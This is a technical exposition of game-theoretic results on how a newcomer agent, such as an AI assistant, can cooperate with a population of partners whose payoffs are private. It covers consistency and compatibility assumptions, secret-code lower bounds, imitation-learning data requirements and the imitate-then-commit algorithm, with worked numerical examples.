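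The example depends on the standard definition of Pareto dominance. Under the 2024 definition, the outcome worth 3 and 2 would also count as Pareto-optimal, and the partner's benchmark would fall to 2. The partner always gets at least 2 in these games, so the newcomer would have no altruistic regret whatever it did.

The argument does not depend on partners being completely indifferent to their own actions, which may seem artificial. Suppose that both players get 1 if they match and nothing if they don't. The partner also gets a bonus of 2 whenever the newcomer plays A, if it is of the first type, or B, if it is of the second. A consistent partner of either type now has a good reason to match the newcomer, and will do so. If the newcomer settles on A, both types will therefore play A, even though the first type then gets 3, the most it could hope for, and the second gets only 1, when B/B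 would have given it 3.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove a fact about regret that explains why this works. Write G(b, a) for the partner's payoff when it plays b and the newcomer plays a. Now replace it with

$$G'(b,a)=c\,G(b,a)+u(a),\qquad c>0 .$$

The added term u(a) depends only on the newcomer's action, so it cancels out when the partner compares its own actions. The partner's regret changes only by the scale factor c, so a learning rule that keeps regret small under the original payoffs also does so under the new ones. Even a newcomer who knew how its partner would reply to everything could not work out u from those replies. Yet u may be most of what an assistant needs to know, since it describes how the partner wants the newcomer to behave.

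Loftin and colleagues argued in 2024 that consistent agents have no reason to communicate their types. This is true only if the agents care solely about external regret. In game 1, a partner who got the newcomer to understand its wish would earn 4 instead of 2 for the rest of the game, and sending a signal would not reduce its payoff. External regret does not include this benefit because it holds the newcomer's actions fixed. Real partners often complain or explain what they want, so the theorem is about the worst case. But even a willing partner needs a signal that the newcomer can interpret, and consistency does not provide one.

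Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner can hide payoffs that do affect its replies. In their problem, a leader tries to maximise its own payoff against a no-regret learner. The leader chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left or Right. Top earns the leader nothing. Bottom earns it 1 if the learner plays Left, and a small amount, say 0.1, if the learner plays Right. The learner has one of two payoff matrices:

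- Right is always better for it. The leader can then do no better than Bottom, for 0.1 per round.
- It wants to match the leader, by playing Left against Top and Right against Bottom. The leader can then play Top slightly more than half the time, which makes Left the best reply, and earn almost 0.5 per round.

The learner starts by playing Right whichever matrix it has. If it is the matching type, this causes no regret as long as the leader mostly plays Bottom. A leader who wants to do well against the other type has to play Bottom nearly all the time, so it never discovers that it could do better against the matching type. If the leader strays too far from Bottom, the learner switches to a standard no-regret rule, which keeps it consistent. For every leader's algorithm, there is a no-regret learner who defeats it like this. But the amount of straying the learner tolerates has to suit the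 leader, so there may be no single learner that defeats every leader.

A leader that knows more about the learning rule can solve its problem. Zhang and colleagues give methods for two narrower classes of learners. In one class, the learner has only two actions and always adjusts its play in the direction that raises its payoff. The leader first experiments to estimate when each reply is best for the learner, then commits to a strategy with a small margin for error. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result from Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, that a leader can learn to steer learners whose regret stays small over every stretch of the game rather than just in total. These methods would not help a newcomer in Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' two games, because they recover the partner's best replies, and in those games every reply is equally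 good.

### Compatibility alone

Suppose instead that members of the population cooperate well with one another but need not be consistent. Then nothing limits how they treat an outsider. For example, they may use grim-trigger strategies, which cooperate until the partner makes one wrong move and then punish the partner for the rest of the game. Two members never make the wrong move with each other, so the threat does not affect their compatibility.

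A newcomer to this population can at least try to copy its members, and one who imitated a member perfectly would get everything that a member gets. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 gives a lower bound on how much a newcomer loses by having to learn this imitation from data, using a population whose members test each other with a challenge and response.

The game in their proof has only one type, so everyone knows everyone's payoffs. Each of the N actions has a fixed value to the player who chooses it, whatever the other player does. The first N − 1 actions are worth 1 and the last is worth nothing. Members play as follows:

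1. For the first k − 1 stages, each member chooses among the N − 1 good actions at random. The resulting sequence is its challenge.
2. At stage k, each member answers with the good action that a shared code assigns to the other's challenge.
3. If the partner's answer was right, the member goes on choosing good actions. If it was wrong, the member plays the worthless action in all the remaining T − k stages.

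Two members always pass the test and earn 1 at every stage, so they are compatible to any degree of precision. A newcomer who answers wrongly still earns 1 per stage if it chooses good actions, because its payoff does not depend on its partner. But after a wrong answer the partner gives up its own payoff for the rest of the game, so a newcomer meant to help that partner fails completely.

If the newcomer has records of K earlier episodes between members, its expected altruistic regret is at least

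$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}.$$

This bound follows from a counting argument. Each episode contains two challenges with their answers, so the newcomer has 2K answers to study. A challenge with probability at most 1/(2K + 1) has at least a 1/e chance, or about 37%, of never appearing in those 2K draws. A population can make cooperation difficult by having one common challenge and spreading up to half of the total probability over all the others. There are (N − 1)^(k−1) − 1 others, which gives the last factor in the bound. When a challenge is missing from its records, the newcomer has to guess among N − 1 answers and is wrong with probability (N − 2)/(N − 1). The partner loses T − k for each wrong answer.

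With five actions, a ten-stage test and 100 stages in total, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible challenges. If a newcomer fails the test, its partner loses the remaining 90 units of payoff. The bound stays at its maximum of about 12.4 units until the newcomer has seen roughly 262,000 episodes, then falls in proportion to the amount of data. Each extra test stage quadruples the number of challenges, and therefore the data needed.

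For comparison, the last column below gives the expected loss if all challenges are equally likely and the newcomer guesses whenever it meets one it hasn't seen.

| Recorded episodes | Lower bound from the theorem | Loss with equally likely challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 67.5 |
| 100,000 | 12.4 | 31.5 |
| 262,000 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 0.03 |

The real loss can be several times higher than the bound when there is little data, and far lower when there is a lot. It can be far lower because, in the theorem, the population can differ for each dataset size, with challenges just rare enough to be missing from the data. A newcomer who faces one fixed population and keeps collecting records will eventually see every challenge that matters.

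The theorem also assumes a code with no pattern, so knowing the answers to 100,000 challenges doesn't help predict the answer to the next one. Human customs usually have a pattern. If the rule were "answer with whatever your partner did first", a newcomer could work it out from a handful of episodes. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every compatible population, but a newcomer who can guess what kind of rule its partners use may need much less data.

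Even so, the two assumptions differ in how much data can help. Unlimited records would let the newcomer perfectly copy a member of a compatible population, but they don't reduce its loss in the type-hiding games.

### Partners who can adapt in any way

A newcomer without any records might hope to learn to cooperate during the game. Loftin and Oliehoek studied this in 2022, without requiring the partner to be rational. Loftin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a newcomer to a compatible but inconsistent population is in the same position, because the population's members may do anything once an outsider has made a mistake.

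In the 2022 model, Alice chooses a learning algorithm for a game that goes on forever. She knows her own payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. Her adaptive regret is the long-run average payoff she would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start, with Bob reacting to it, minus the average she actually earns.

The difficulty already appears in a game where Alice has two actions and Bob has three. The numbers are Alice's payoffs.

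| Alice / Bob | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies. In one, he plays b₁ until Alice plays a₂, and then b₃ forever. In the other, he plays b₂ until she plays a₁, and then b₃ forever. Alice could get 2 per stage against either strategy if she knew which one Bob was using. But she has to guess on her first move, and if she guesses wrong, she gets 1 per stage for the rest of the game. The best average she can guarantee is 3/2, by choosing her first action at random and sticking to it.

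Grim-trigger partners never forgive, so Loftin and Oliehoek next considered partners who always do. They call Bob's strategy open-ended if Alice's long-run average payoff from committing to a given action is the same after any history as it would have been at the start. This means early mistakes have no permanent effect, but the definition doesn't limit how long Bob may take to adjust to Alice's action.

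Ordinary learners can be slow in this way. Suppose Bob uses fictitious play in the game above, with the same payoffs as Alice, and she has played a₁ for the first 1,000 stages. If she now switches to a₂, he will keep playing b₁ for about another 1,000 stages, because most of the actions he has seen from her are still a₁. She gets nothing during that time, even though a₂ would eventually be worth 2. Earlier algorithms had guarantees against adaptive partners, but those guarantees relied on a fixed or slowly growing trial period being long enough to judge an action. Fictitious play violates that assumption, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that it is open-ended when both players have the same payoffs.

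The paper's main theorem shows that forgiveness is not enough. Alice and Bob play a coordination game with N actions, in which she gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For any algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob who leaves her with substantial regret. The proof treats two kinds of learner separately.

Some learners eventually settle on one action. If Alice is one of them, Bob can pick an action e that she has at most a 1/N chance of settling on, which must exist because there are N actions. He plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches her if she has just played e and otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice would have earned 1 per stage by committing to e, but she has usually settled on another action and earns 1/N per stage forever. Her regret is therefore at least (N − 2)/N − δ, where Bob can make the tolerance δ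 as small as he likes. With ten actions, this bound is almost 0.8.

Other learners never stop exploring. Whenever Alice switches to a new action, Bob plays at random for so long that she will almost certainly have switched again before he finishes. He starts to match her only if she stays longer than he predicted. Any action would therefore eventually earn her 1 per stage if she stuck to it, but she keeps switching before he starts to match her. Bob allows a smaller chance of error each time she switches, so the chance that she ever stays longer than he predicted is below δ. Alice earns about 1/N per stage, and her regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ, or almost 0.9 with ten actions.

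An algorithm could also decide at random whether to settle. Let γ be the probability that Alice never settles when Bob plays at random, and let x = (N − 2)/N − δ. The Bob designed for learners who settle causes a regret of at least x − γ, and the one designed for learners who keep exploring causes at least γx. Alice does best if these are equal, which happens when γ = x/(1 + x). Her regret is then at least x²/(1 + x). Since x is less than 1, this is more than

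$$\frac12\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2 .$$

For a very small δ, the bound is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches one half as the number of actions grows. Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a more lenient measure, which compares Alice only with what an action would earn after the worst possible start, but the bound stays the same.

The general theorem has to allow partners that no computer could implement. To know how long to wait, Bob has to simulate Alice's algorithm until she has almost certainly switched. The simulation ends if she always keeps exploring, but if she may decide at random to settle for good, the probability that she has switched may never get high enough, and the simulation may run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could avoid regret against every computable open-ended partner. This limitation matters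 less for most learning algorithms in the literature, because they either always settle or never do, and the separate proofs cover those.

A bigger practical limitation is that each Bob knows Alice's algorithm and sets his waiting times to defeat it. A population that developed its habits before she arrived would match her weaknesses this well only by accident.

### What changes if the partner is consistent

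The 2022 model leaves out Bob's payoffs, so we cannot tell from it whether he has any reason to behave as he does. If he and Alice share the same payoffs, most of the Bobs in the proofs act against their own interests.

The grim-trigger Bob plays b₃ forever because Alice once played a₂. If she keeps playing a₂, he gets 1 per stage when b₂ would have given him 2. The Bob designed for learners who settle earns an even smaller share of what he could. With ten actions, he plays at random against an Alice who has chosen the same action thousands of times, and earns 0.1 per stage when he could have had 1, so his external regret is about 0.9 per stage. Loftin and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a consistent agent cannot simply fall back on a "safe" strategy when it meets another agent who adapts.

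The Bob who outwaits restless learners is a harder case. Suppose Alice divides her time equally among ten actions. Bob matches her in a tenth of the stages by playing at random, and no single action would have matched her more often, so he has no regret. He is still not consistent, because he would have high regret against a different partner, for instance one who kept returning to a favourite action and left it each time just before he started to match. But he could fix this by tracking his regret and switching to multiplicative weights if it grew too large. He would then be consistent and would still hold the restless Alice to a tenth of what she could earn.

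A consistent partner can defeat some learners, but in this game he cannot defeat an Alice who picks any action at the start and never changes it. He will very probably match her in nearly every stage, and both will earn almost the highest possible payoff of 1. By the 2022 theorem, every algorithm fails against some forgiving partner in this game, but this very simple one succeeds against consistent partners.

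It succeeds because Alice knows that Bob values all ten ways of matching equally. If he valued some much more than others and only he knew which, she could still get him to match her, but it might be in one of the ways he values least. Theorem 4.3 covers that case, which the 2022 result does not, but only for populations whose members need not cooperate well with one another.

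## Why do both assumptions together still fall short?

The compatibility assumption excludes partners who hide their wishes from everyone, because they cooperate badly with one another. But it still allows partners who cooperate well among themselves and hide their wishes only from strangers. They need a way to recognise one another, and a short secret code is enough.

### A secret opening code

Loftin and colleagues described the construction in 2023. It builds a new population from any socially intelligent population and a chosen sequence of opening moves. Every member of the new population plays this sequence first. If its partner does the same, it carries on as a member of the old population would. If its partner makes a wrong move, it switches at once to any other consistent strategy.

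Both assumptions survive if the code is short relative to εT. With payoffs between 0 and 1, k opening moves add at most k to a member's total regret, and they lower what it earns with another member by at most k. If its regret over the remaining stages is at most r, the member is still consistent as long as

$$\frac{k+r}{T}\le\varepsilon .$$

So the population has a budget of εT units, and the code may use whatever the rest of the game does not need. (The 2023 paper asks for a nearly efficient payoff for "either" player and the later papers for both. The code passes under both wordings, because it costs each member at most k.)

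With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the budget is 10, which allows a ten-move code if r is 0. With two actions there are 1,024 such codes, and a newcomer who tosses a coin for each move passes with probability 1/1,024. No strategy can beat that against every code, because any strategy's chances of passing under the 1,024 codes add up to 1, so its chance under at least one code is 1/1,024 or less. Watching the partner does not help, because the newcomer sees each of the partner's moves only after making its own and cannot recover from a mistake.

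The condition that r is 0 matters because multiplicative weights, the handshake population's fallback rule, guarantees only that expected regret stays below √(T ln N/2). That bound is about 18.6 here, which is more than the budget. At these values, the ten-move code is therefore safe only in games where the fallback cannot cause regret, such as the type-hiding games. Other games need a longer horizon, because the fallback's regret grows with √T while the budget grows with T. Over a million stages, the budget at ε = 0.01 is 10,000. If δ is 0.01, the handshake population needs about 5,570 of that against the worst possible partner, which leaves room for a code of more than 4,000 moves.

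The simplest type-hiding game shows how the code affects a newcomer. Half the players want the other player to choose A, and half want B. Each player earns 1 whenever the other plays the action it wants, and 0 otherwise. A player's own action never changes its own payoff, so it cannot have any regret. Members play the ten-move code, then play the action they want in the eleventh stage, and from then on each plays the action the other wants. If the code contains both actions, a member loses at most nine units during the code and at most one more in the eleventh stage. Each member therefore averages at least 0.99 in a game whose efficient equilibrium is worth 1.

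A member whose partner gets the code wrong plays B for the rest of the game, whatever its own wish. The newcomer learns nothing about that wish, so anything it does will satisfy half of its partners and disappoint the other half. Its expected altruistic regret is about 500 out of 1,000, where another member would have cost the partner at most 10. (As in the earlier type-hiding games, this relies on the standard definition of Pareto dominance.)

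### From a password to a theorem

One recording of two members gives a fixed code away. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore use the challenge and response from their theorem on compatible populations, in which each member opens with random moves and its partner has to answer them by a secret rule. Their Theorem 4.5 covers socially intelligent populations. For any δ and ε above 0, it gives a class of games and a population in which a newcomer with K recorded episodes has an expected altruistic regret of at least

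$$\Omega\!\left((T-k)\,\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{N^{k-2}-1}{2K+1}\right\}\right)\qquad\text{for some }k\ge T\varepsilon .$$

Here k is the length of the test, and Ω stands for an unspecified positive constant that multiplies the expression. The proof has five steps:

1. Choose games in which players must exchange types to reach an efficient outcome, but can be consistent without revealing them.
2. Take a population that is socially intelligent in these games, such as one with a handshake.
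3. Put the k-stage test in front of the handshake. Members always pass, so they lose at most the opening stages.
4. Let a member whose partner answers wrongly switch to a consistent strategy that is the same for every type.
5. A newcomer who meets a challenge missing from its records has to guess the answer. If it guesses wrong, it never finds out its partner's type, and on average the partner loses a constant amount in each of the remaining T − k stages.

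In the earlier theorem, a partner who received a wrong answer gave up its own payoff for the rest of the game, which a consistent partner cannot do. Here the partner has no regret, and the damage comes entirely from the newcomer not knowing what the partner wants.

Setting K to zero gives the zero-shot claim. The fraction becomes N^(k−2) − 1, which is at least 1 when the test has at least three stages, so the minimum is 1/2 and the bound is proportional to T − k. The test takes up only about a fraction ε of the game, so the loss grows in proportion to T. A longer game doesn't help the newcomer, whose partner keeps losing the same amount per stage.

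For a newcomer with no data, the plain password is a harsher test than the challenge and response. With two actions, the newcomer can guess a one-move answer correctly half the time, which would halve its loss in the wishing game to about a quarter per stage. The challenge and response makes a difference only once there are recordings to study.

The theorem sets a minimum test length, k ≥ Tε, while its proof sketch sets a maximum, k − 1 ≤ Tε. The maximum keeps the population socially intelligent, since a test that filled the whole game would leave members no time to cooperate. Rounding Tε down and adding 1 satisfies both conditions. If Tε is 10, that gives 11 stages. A test of 10 stages also satisfies both and stays within the budget worked out above.

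The argument supports the claim that for every strategy a designer might choose, there is a socially intelligent population that defeats it. The theorem as written claims that a single population defeats every strategy, which is too strong, because a newcomer that happened to have the right secret rule built in would pass every test. Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, states the zero-shot result in the weaker form, with a loss of about 1 − 1/N, but gives no proof alongside it. The wishing game produces the same loss if there are N actions and N equally common wishes, since a newcomer who fails the code then guesses the wish correctly one time in N.

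Loftin and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2024 by counting histories. If M is the number of different k-stage openings in the newcomer's records, they put its chance of failing the test at

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N^{k}}\right)\left(1-\frac{M}{N^{2k}}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of guessing a k-move sequence wrongly, and the second is the share of openings that the records don't contain. The paper's expanded version of this product has 1/N where it should have 1/Nᵏ. For two actions, ten stages and no records, the correct chance of failure is 1,023 in 1,024, but the misprinted version gives one half. The error also affects the paper's formula for how much data a newcomer needs. For a 10% chance of failure, the printed formula requires about 965 million different openings, although only about 1.05 million exist. The corrected formula requires about 944,000.

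The last step of the 2024 proof has a more serious problem. It calculates the partner's loss from the payoffs of the type the newcomer wrongly believes it is facing, but the loss depends on the partner's real type. The 2025 version avoids this error by building on the type-hiding games.

### What if the partner's payoffs were public?

A newcomer to the wishing game doesn't need the secret code, even though these proofs focus mostly on it. The table gives the partner's average loss under three assumptions about what the newcomer knows.

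| What the newcomer knows | What it can do | Loss per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the code nor the wish | Guess | About 0.5 |
| The code, and how members announce wishes | Pass the test and read the partner's wish | About 0.006 |
| The partner's wish, but not the code | Play that action from the first stage | 0 |

In the last row, the newcomer will almost certainly fail the code, and it makes no difference.

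The same holds in general. Suppose the newcomer knows both players' payoffs. It picks a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium (σ₁\*, σ₂\*) and plays its own half, σ₁\*, at every stage, whatever the partner does. If the partner had answered with σ₂\* throughout, it would have earned an average of G(σ₂\*, σ₁\*; θ₂), which is at least the benchmark v₂(θ). The partner's best single action in hindsight would have earned at least as much, because a mixed strategy earns only an average of what its actions earn. A consistent partner comes within ε of that best action, except with probability δ, when it could fall short by as much as 1. If Ḡ₂ is the partner's average payoff per stage, then

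$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar G_2\big]\ge v_2(\theta)-\varepsilon-\delta .$$

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the newcomer's expected altruistic regret is at most 0.02 per stage. The newcomer needs no data and no knowledge of the population's conventions. The partner may spot an outsider at the first move and switch to its fallback, but the bound still holds because the fallback is also consistent and the derivation uses only consistency.

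So the zero-shot result depends on payoffs being private. With public payoffs, compatibility isn't even needed.

This seems to contradict the 2023 paper, in which both players know the payoffs. Loftin and colleagues argue there that secret codes make learning to cooperate with every socially intelligent agent as hard as learning to cooperate with every consistent one. In a footnote, they add that this "is known to be impossible in general" and cite the 2022 theorem on adaptive partners.

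The two claims use different measures of success. The derivation above compares the partner's payoff in a finite game with the partner's worst efficient equilibrium. Loftin and Oliehoek measured the newcomer's own long-run payoff in an infinite game, and they did not require its partner to be consistent. The 2022 theorem therefore does not establish the footnote's claim. The 2023 paper is less definite in its discussion of related work, which says that a "universally cooperative" agent might use its partner's consistency to cooperate without a convention, and its conclusion lists the question as open. If success is measured by the partner's payoff, the answer is yes when payoffs are public and, by Theorem 4.5, no when they are private.

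The newcomer's own payoff is harder to protect, even with public payoffs. The newcomer does well in the example of the two surgeons. If an experienced newcomer is always Cautious, an inexperienced colleague's best reply is clearly Cautious too, since any other pace lowers the colleague's payoff by at least 2 out of a range of 5. If ε is 0.01, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the colleague departs from Cautious in at most 2.5% of the operations and the newcomer averages more than 6.9 out of a possible 7.

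The newcomer can do worse in Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, the newcomer dares two-thirds of the time, and the partner earns 4/3 whether it dares or yields. A partner who always dares is still consistent, but it leaves the newcomer with 1/3 per stage instead of 4/3. Bandyopadhyay makes the same point about human partners, who can break ties against an AI.

Ties like this are usually avoidable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Deng and colleagues that, under mild conditions, a player who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can earn almost as much as it would from the best commitment. Their own example of a learner that hides its payoffs shows that this guarantee disappears when the payoffs are private. They measured the other player's payoff rather than the learner's, so it is reassuring that privacy makes the difference by that measure too.

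Private payoffs can cause trouble even when partners aren't hiding anything. The newcomer could try to work out a partner's payoffs by testing how it replies to different actions. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* shows how to turn a list of such tests into repeated play against a learner, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of tests. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis attribute this to the learner carrying its history from one interaction to the next. If each new test has to last as long as all the earlier play combined before the partner responds to it, every test doubles the length of the game, and ten tests make it about a thousand times longer.

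The type of learner can greatly affect how long it takes to find the best commitment. In a game with M actions from the 2023 paper by Brown and colleagues, this takes a number of rounds polynomial in M against one class of learners and exponential in M against another. Learners in the first class keep a stricter form of regret small, which also counts what they would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it. Learners in the second class, which includes multiplicative weights, favour the actions with the highest average payoff so far.

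### Are secret codes too contrived?

Theorem 4.5 is a worst-case result. It shows that consistency and compatibility do not rule out populations that use a code, such as a ten-move password, but it does not establish how common they are. Such populations may never occur in practice, and hospitals, for example, don't give surgeons passwords of this kind. If one population in twenty behaved like the one in the wishing game and the newcomer did perfectly with the rest, its average loss would be 0.025 per stage, which many designers would accept. But a designer who relies on codes being rare is making a third assumption, which neither consistency nor compatibility supports.

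Strict codes would also be fragile if members made random mistakes, but members could use more lenient codes instead. Loftin and colleagues asked in 2023 how well cooperation among socially intelligent agents would survive such mistakes. If each member gets 1% of its moves wrong, two members who use a strict ten-move code will lock each other out 18% of the time, so their population would hardly count as compatible. If members forgave one wrong move in ten, they would lock each other out in less than 1% of games, and a stranger who guessed at random would still get in only about 1% of the time.

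A pattern of behaviour can also act as a code without anyone intending it to. Bandyopadhyay gives the example of factory robots that recognise their own kind by a hard-coded blink pattern. Loftin and Oliehoek thought it plausible that an agent would switch to a poor but safe strategy when a partner does not start as expected. Groups also form arbitrary conventions without meaning to exclude anyone, and an unfamiliar convention can be as much of an obstacle to a newcomer as a password.

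A variant of the wishing game shows this. Suppose the newcomer is an assistant with no wishes of its own, and its partners wish for A or for B. There are two possible populations, and in both of them agents use their first two moves to announce their type:

| Type | Opening in population 1 | Opening in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No wish | A, A | A, A |
| Wishes for A | B, A | B, B |
| Wishes for B | B, B | B, A |

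After the opening, members grant each other's wishes, and they play A with a partner who has no wish. Both populations are socially intelligent, since nobody can have regret and members lose at most two stages. The newcomer opens with A, A, which is correct in both populations. Its partner accepts it as a member, announces its wish honestly and then plays A for the rest of the game.

The newcomer still can't tell what the partner wants, because the signal B, A is a request for A in one population and for B in the other. If it interprets the signals correctly for population 1, it misreads every partner in population 2. Hedging doesn't help, because it loses in one population whatever it gains in the other. So whatever strategy the newcomer uses, the partners in at least one population lose an average of at least half a unit per stage. This is the simplest form of the misunderstanding between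 the two hospitals, and it involves no password, suspicion or punishment.

A real partner would probably try again after seeing that its request had failed. Neither assumption requires this, but a further assumption might. In 2022, Loftin and Oliehoek suggested assuming that an agent uses the simplest of its best replies to the partners it expects. An agent that expects to meet only members has no use for a rule about wrong passwords, so this assumption would remove the secret code. It would not help the newcomer choose between the two populations in the table, because their conventions are equally simple.

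## How much does observing the population help?

A newcomer can learn from a single recording which of the two announcement conventions its partners use. If one member opened with B and then A, and the other played A from then on, that opening must be a request for A.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the newcomer K recordings, called episodes. In each episode, two members picked at random from the population play all T stages. The recording contains every action and both players' types. Including the types is a generous assumption, because a hospital can look up how experienced two surgeons were but probably has no record of what each wanted from a colleague.

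### Copying a member for the whole game

The obvious plan is to do whatever a member would do. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how much data this takes. Their imitator looks up its current situation in the recordings. If the expert has been there before, the imitator chooses each action as often as the expert did, and otherwise it picks at random. With S possible situations and H steps, its expected shortfall is at most about

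$$\frac{S H^2\log K}{K},$$

up to a constant factor. No method can guarantee better than about SH²/K, even if the expert never randomises and the imitator can ask it for advice during play.

H is squared because mistakes compound. Suppose an imitator errs in 1% of its steps and earns nothing after its first error. Over 100 steps, it loses about 37% of the expert's payoff, rather than 1%. A newcomer who fails a population's test is in much the same position.

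Members of a population often randomise, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that an imitator doesn't have to learn the exact probabilities in every situation. It can instead copy whatever the expert did on the first recorded visit to each situation. That action was itself a random draw from the expert's probabilities, so on average this imitator does as well as the expert until it reaches a situation missing from the recordings, and its losses come from those unseen situations. It also does as well, on average, as an imitator that matches the frequencies of the expert's recorded actions.

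In a repeated game, each history is a separate situation. With two actions per player and 100 stages, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁹ histories at which the newcomer has to act. Knowing how the environment responds would reduce the data needed, but here the environment is the partner, whose strategy the newcomer doesn't know.

### Imitate, then commit

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose copying a member only for a short opening of T̃ stages, and then relying on the partner's consistency. Their algorithm, imitate-then-commit, works as follows:

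1. Take the recordings and the opening length T̃ as inputs.
2. Build an imitation strategy from the recordings, by matching frequencies after every recorded history and choosing at random after any other.
3. Follow this strategy for T̃ stages.
4. For each partner action j, compute the share zⱼ of the opening in which the partner played j. Also compute xⱼ, the frequencies with which the newcomer chose its own actions in those same stages.
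5. Pick one of the mixed strategies xⱼ at random, with probability zⱼ.
6. Draw every remaining action from that mixed strategy, whatever the partner does.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to picking a random stage from the opening, checking what the partner did in it, and committing to the way the newcomer behaved whenever the partner did that.

The commitment works because the partner can always go on playing j against xⱼ, and its best reply is at least as good. If G(b, x; θ₂) is the partner's payoff from playing b against x, then

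$$\sum_j z_j\,G(j,x_j;\theta_2)\;\le\;\sum_j z_j\max_b G(b,x_j;\theta_2).$$

The left side is the partner's average payoff in the opening, and the right side is the payoff it can expect from its best reply to the commitment. If the opening went well for the partner, the rest of the game should go at least as well on average.

The algorithm only counts actions and never estimates the partner's type, although Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the opening as a way for the newcomer to learn it. The algorithm can avoid the problem of hidden payoffs because two members who play an opening together have already learned what they need to know about each other, and their joint play reflects it.

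Mistakes in the opening carry over, however. In the coordination game where A/A is worth 2 to each player and B/B is worth 1, suppose a ten-stage opening contains seven A/A, one B/B and two mismatches, one each way. The partner played A eight times, and the newcomer matched it in seven of them. So with probability 0.8, the newcomer commits to playing A seven-eighths of the time and B the rest. Otherwise it commits to a 50–50 mix. In both cases the partner does best by playing A, which earns it an average of 1.6, slightly more than its 1.5 in the opening. But it would have earned 2 if the newcomer had committed to always playing A.

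### Partners who take turns

The random choice in step 5 matters most when members alternate between equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, both players earn nothing unless they match. A/A is worth 2 to the newcomer and 1 to the partner, and B/B is worth 1 to the newcomer and 2 to the partner. Suppose the members of a population alternate between A/A and B/B, so that a ten-stage opening has five of each.

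Whenever the partner played A or B, the newcomer played the same action. The newcomer therefore tosses a coin to choose A or B and plays that action for the rest of the game. The partner's best reply is to match, which earns it 1 or 2 per stage. Its average is 1.5, the same as it earned by taking turns.

If the newcomer instead kept alternating, consistency would guarantee the partner much less. The partner's best single action would be B, which earns 2 half the time, or 1 on average. A partner who ignored the pattern and always played B would therefore have no regret. The newcomer's committing to a 50–50 mix would also guarantee the partner only 1.

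The coin toss preserves the average across partners but ends the turn-taking for each of them. Half of them get 2 per stage from then on, and the other half get 1, a third less than they would get with another member. Altruistic regret doesn't count this loss, because the partner's worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium is also worth 1. A designer who cares about fairness within each relationship might prefer to keep alternating and commit only if the partner stops cooperating.

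### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.3 makes two assumptions about the population. Its members are (δ₀, ε₀, T)-consistent, so their regret is small over the whole game. They are also (δ₁, ε₁, T̃)-compatible, which means that two members are already doing nearly as well as in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium when their payoffs are averaged over the opening alone. The newcomer's expected altruistic regret per stage is then at most

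$$\delta(K)+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\frac{T-\tilde T}{T}\,(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0),\qquad \delta(K)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\log K}{K}\right\}.$$

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| δ(K) | The newcomer's opening differs from a member's |
| ε₁ | Two members fall slightly short of an efficient equilibrium during the opening |
| δ₁ | Two members fail to cooperate in the opening |
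| ε₀ | The partner's reply to the commitment is slightly worse than its best |
| δ₀ | The partner's regret turns out larger than ε₀ |

The last two terms apply only to the T − T̃ stages after the opening. The first term, δ(K), bounds the total variation distance between the openings that the newcomer and its partner produce and those that two members produce. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If δ(K) is 0.03 and two members would do well in 99% of openings, the newcomer and its partner do well in at least 96%.

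With two actions and a five-stage opening, N^(2(T̃+1)) is 2¹², or 4,096. A million episodes give an imitation error of about 0.28, and ten million reduce it to about 0.03. If ε₀, δ₀, ε₁ and δ₁ are all 0.01, the whole bound is about 0.07 with ten million episodes. Imitating for 100 stages would replace 2¹² with 2²⁰². The next table shows how many episodes the formula requires for an imitation error of 0.1 when there are two actions.

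| Opening length | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 3.1 million |
| 10 | 9.6 billion |
| 100 | about 10⁶⁶ |

These numbers are rough because Rajaraman and colleagues leave a constant unspecified, which the formula sets to 1. The formula also overcounts histories. In a five-stage opening, the newcomer has to act after only 341 different histories, not 4,096. With 341, the error for a million episodes would be about 0.02. But a more careful count wouldn't change how fast the requirement grows.

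The 2024 version by Loftin and colleagues needs more data, because its error term has an extra factor of T̃ and another equal to the number of types. The 2025 version removes the second factor by having the newcomer ignore its own type and imitate the average member. This is safe only if the two players' types are independent, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose a hospital always pairs surgeons of equal experience, and experienced surgeons open with Fast while the others open with Cautious. In the recordings, the first moves always match. A newcomer that imitates the average surgeon opens with Fast or Cautious at random, so it fails to match its partner half the time, however many recordings it has.

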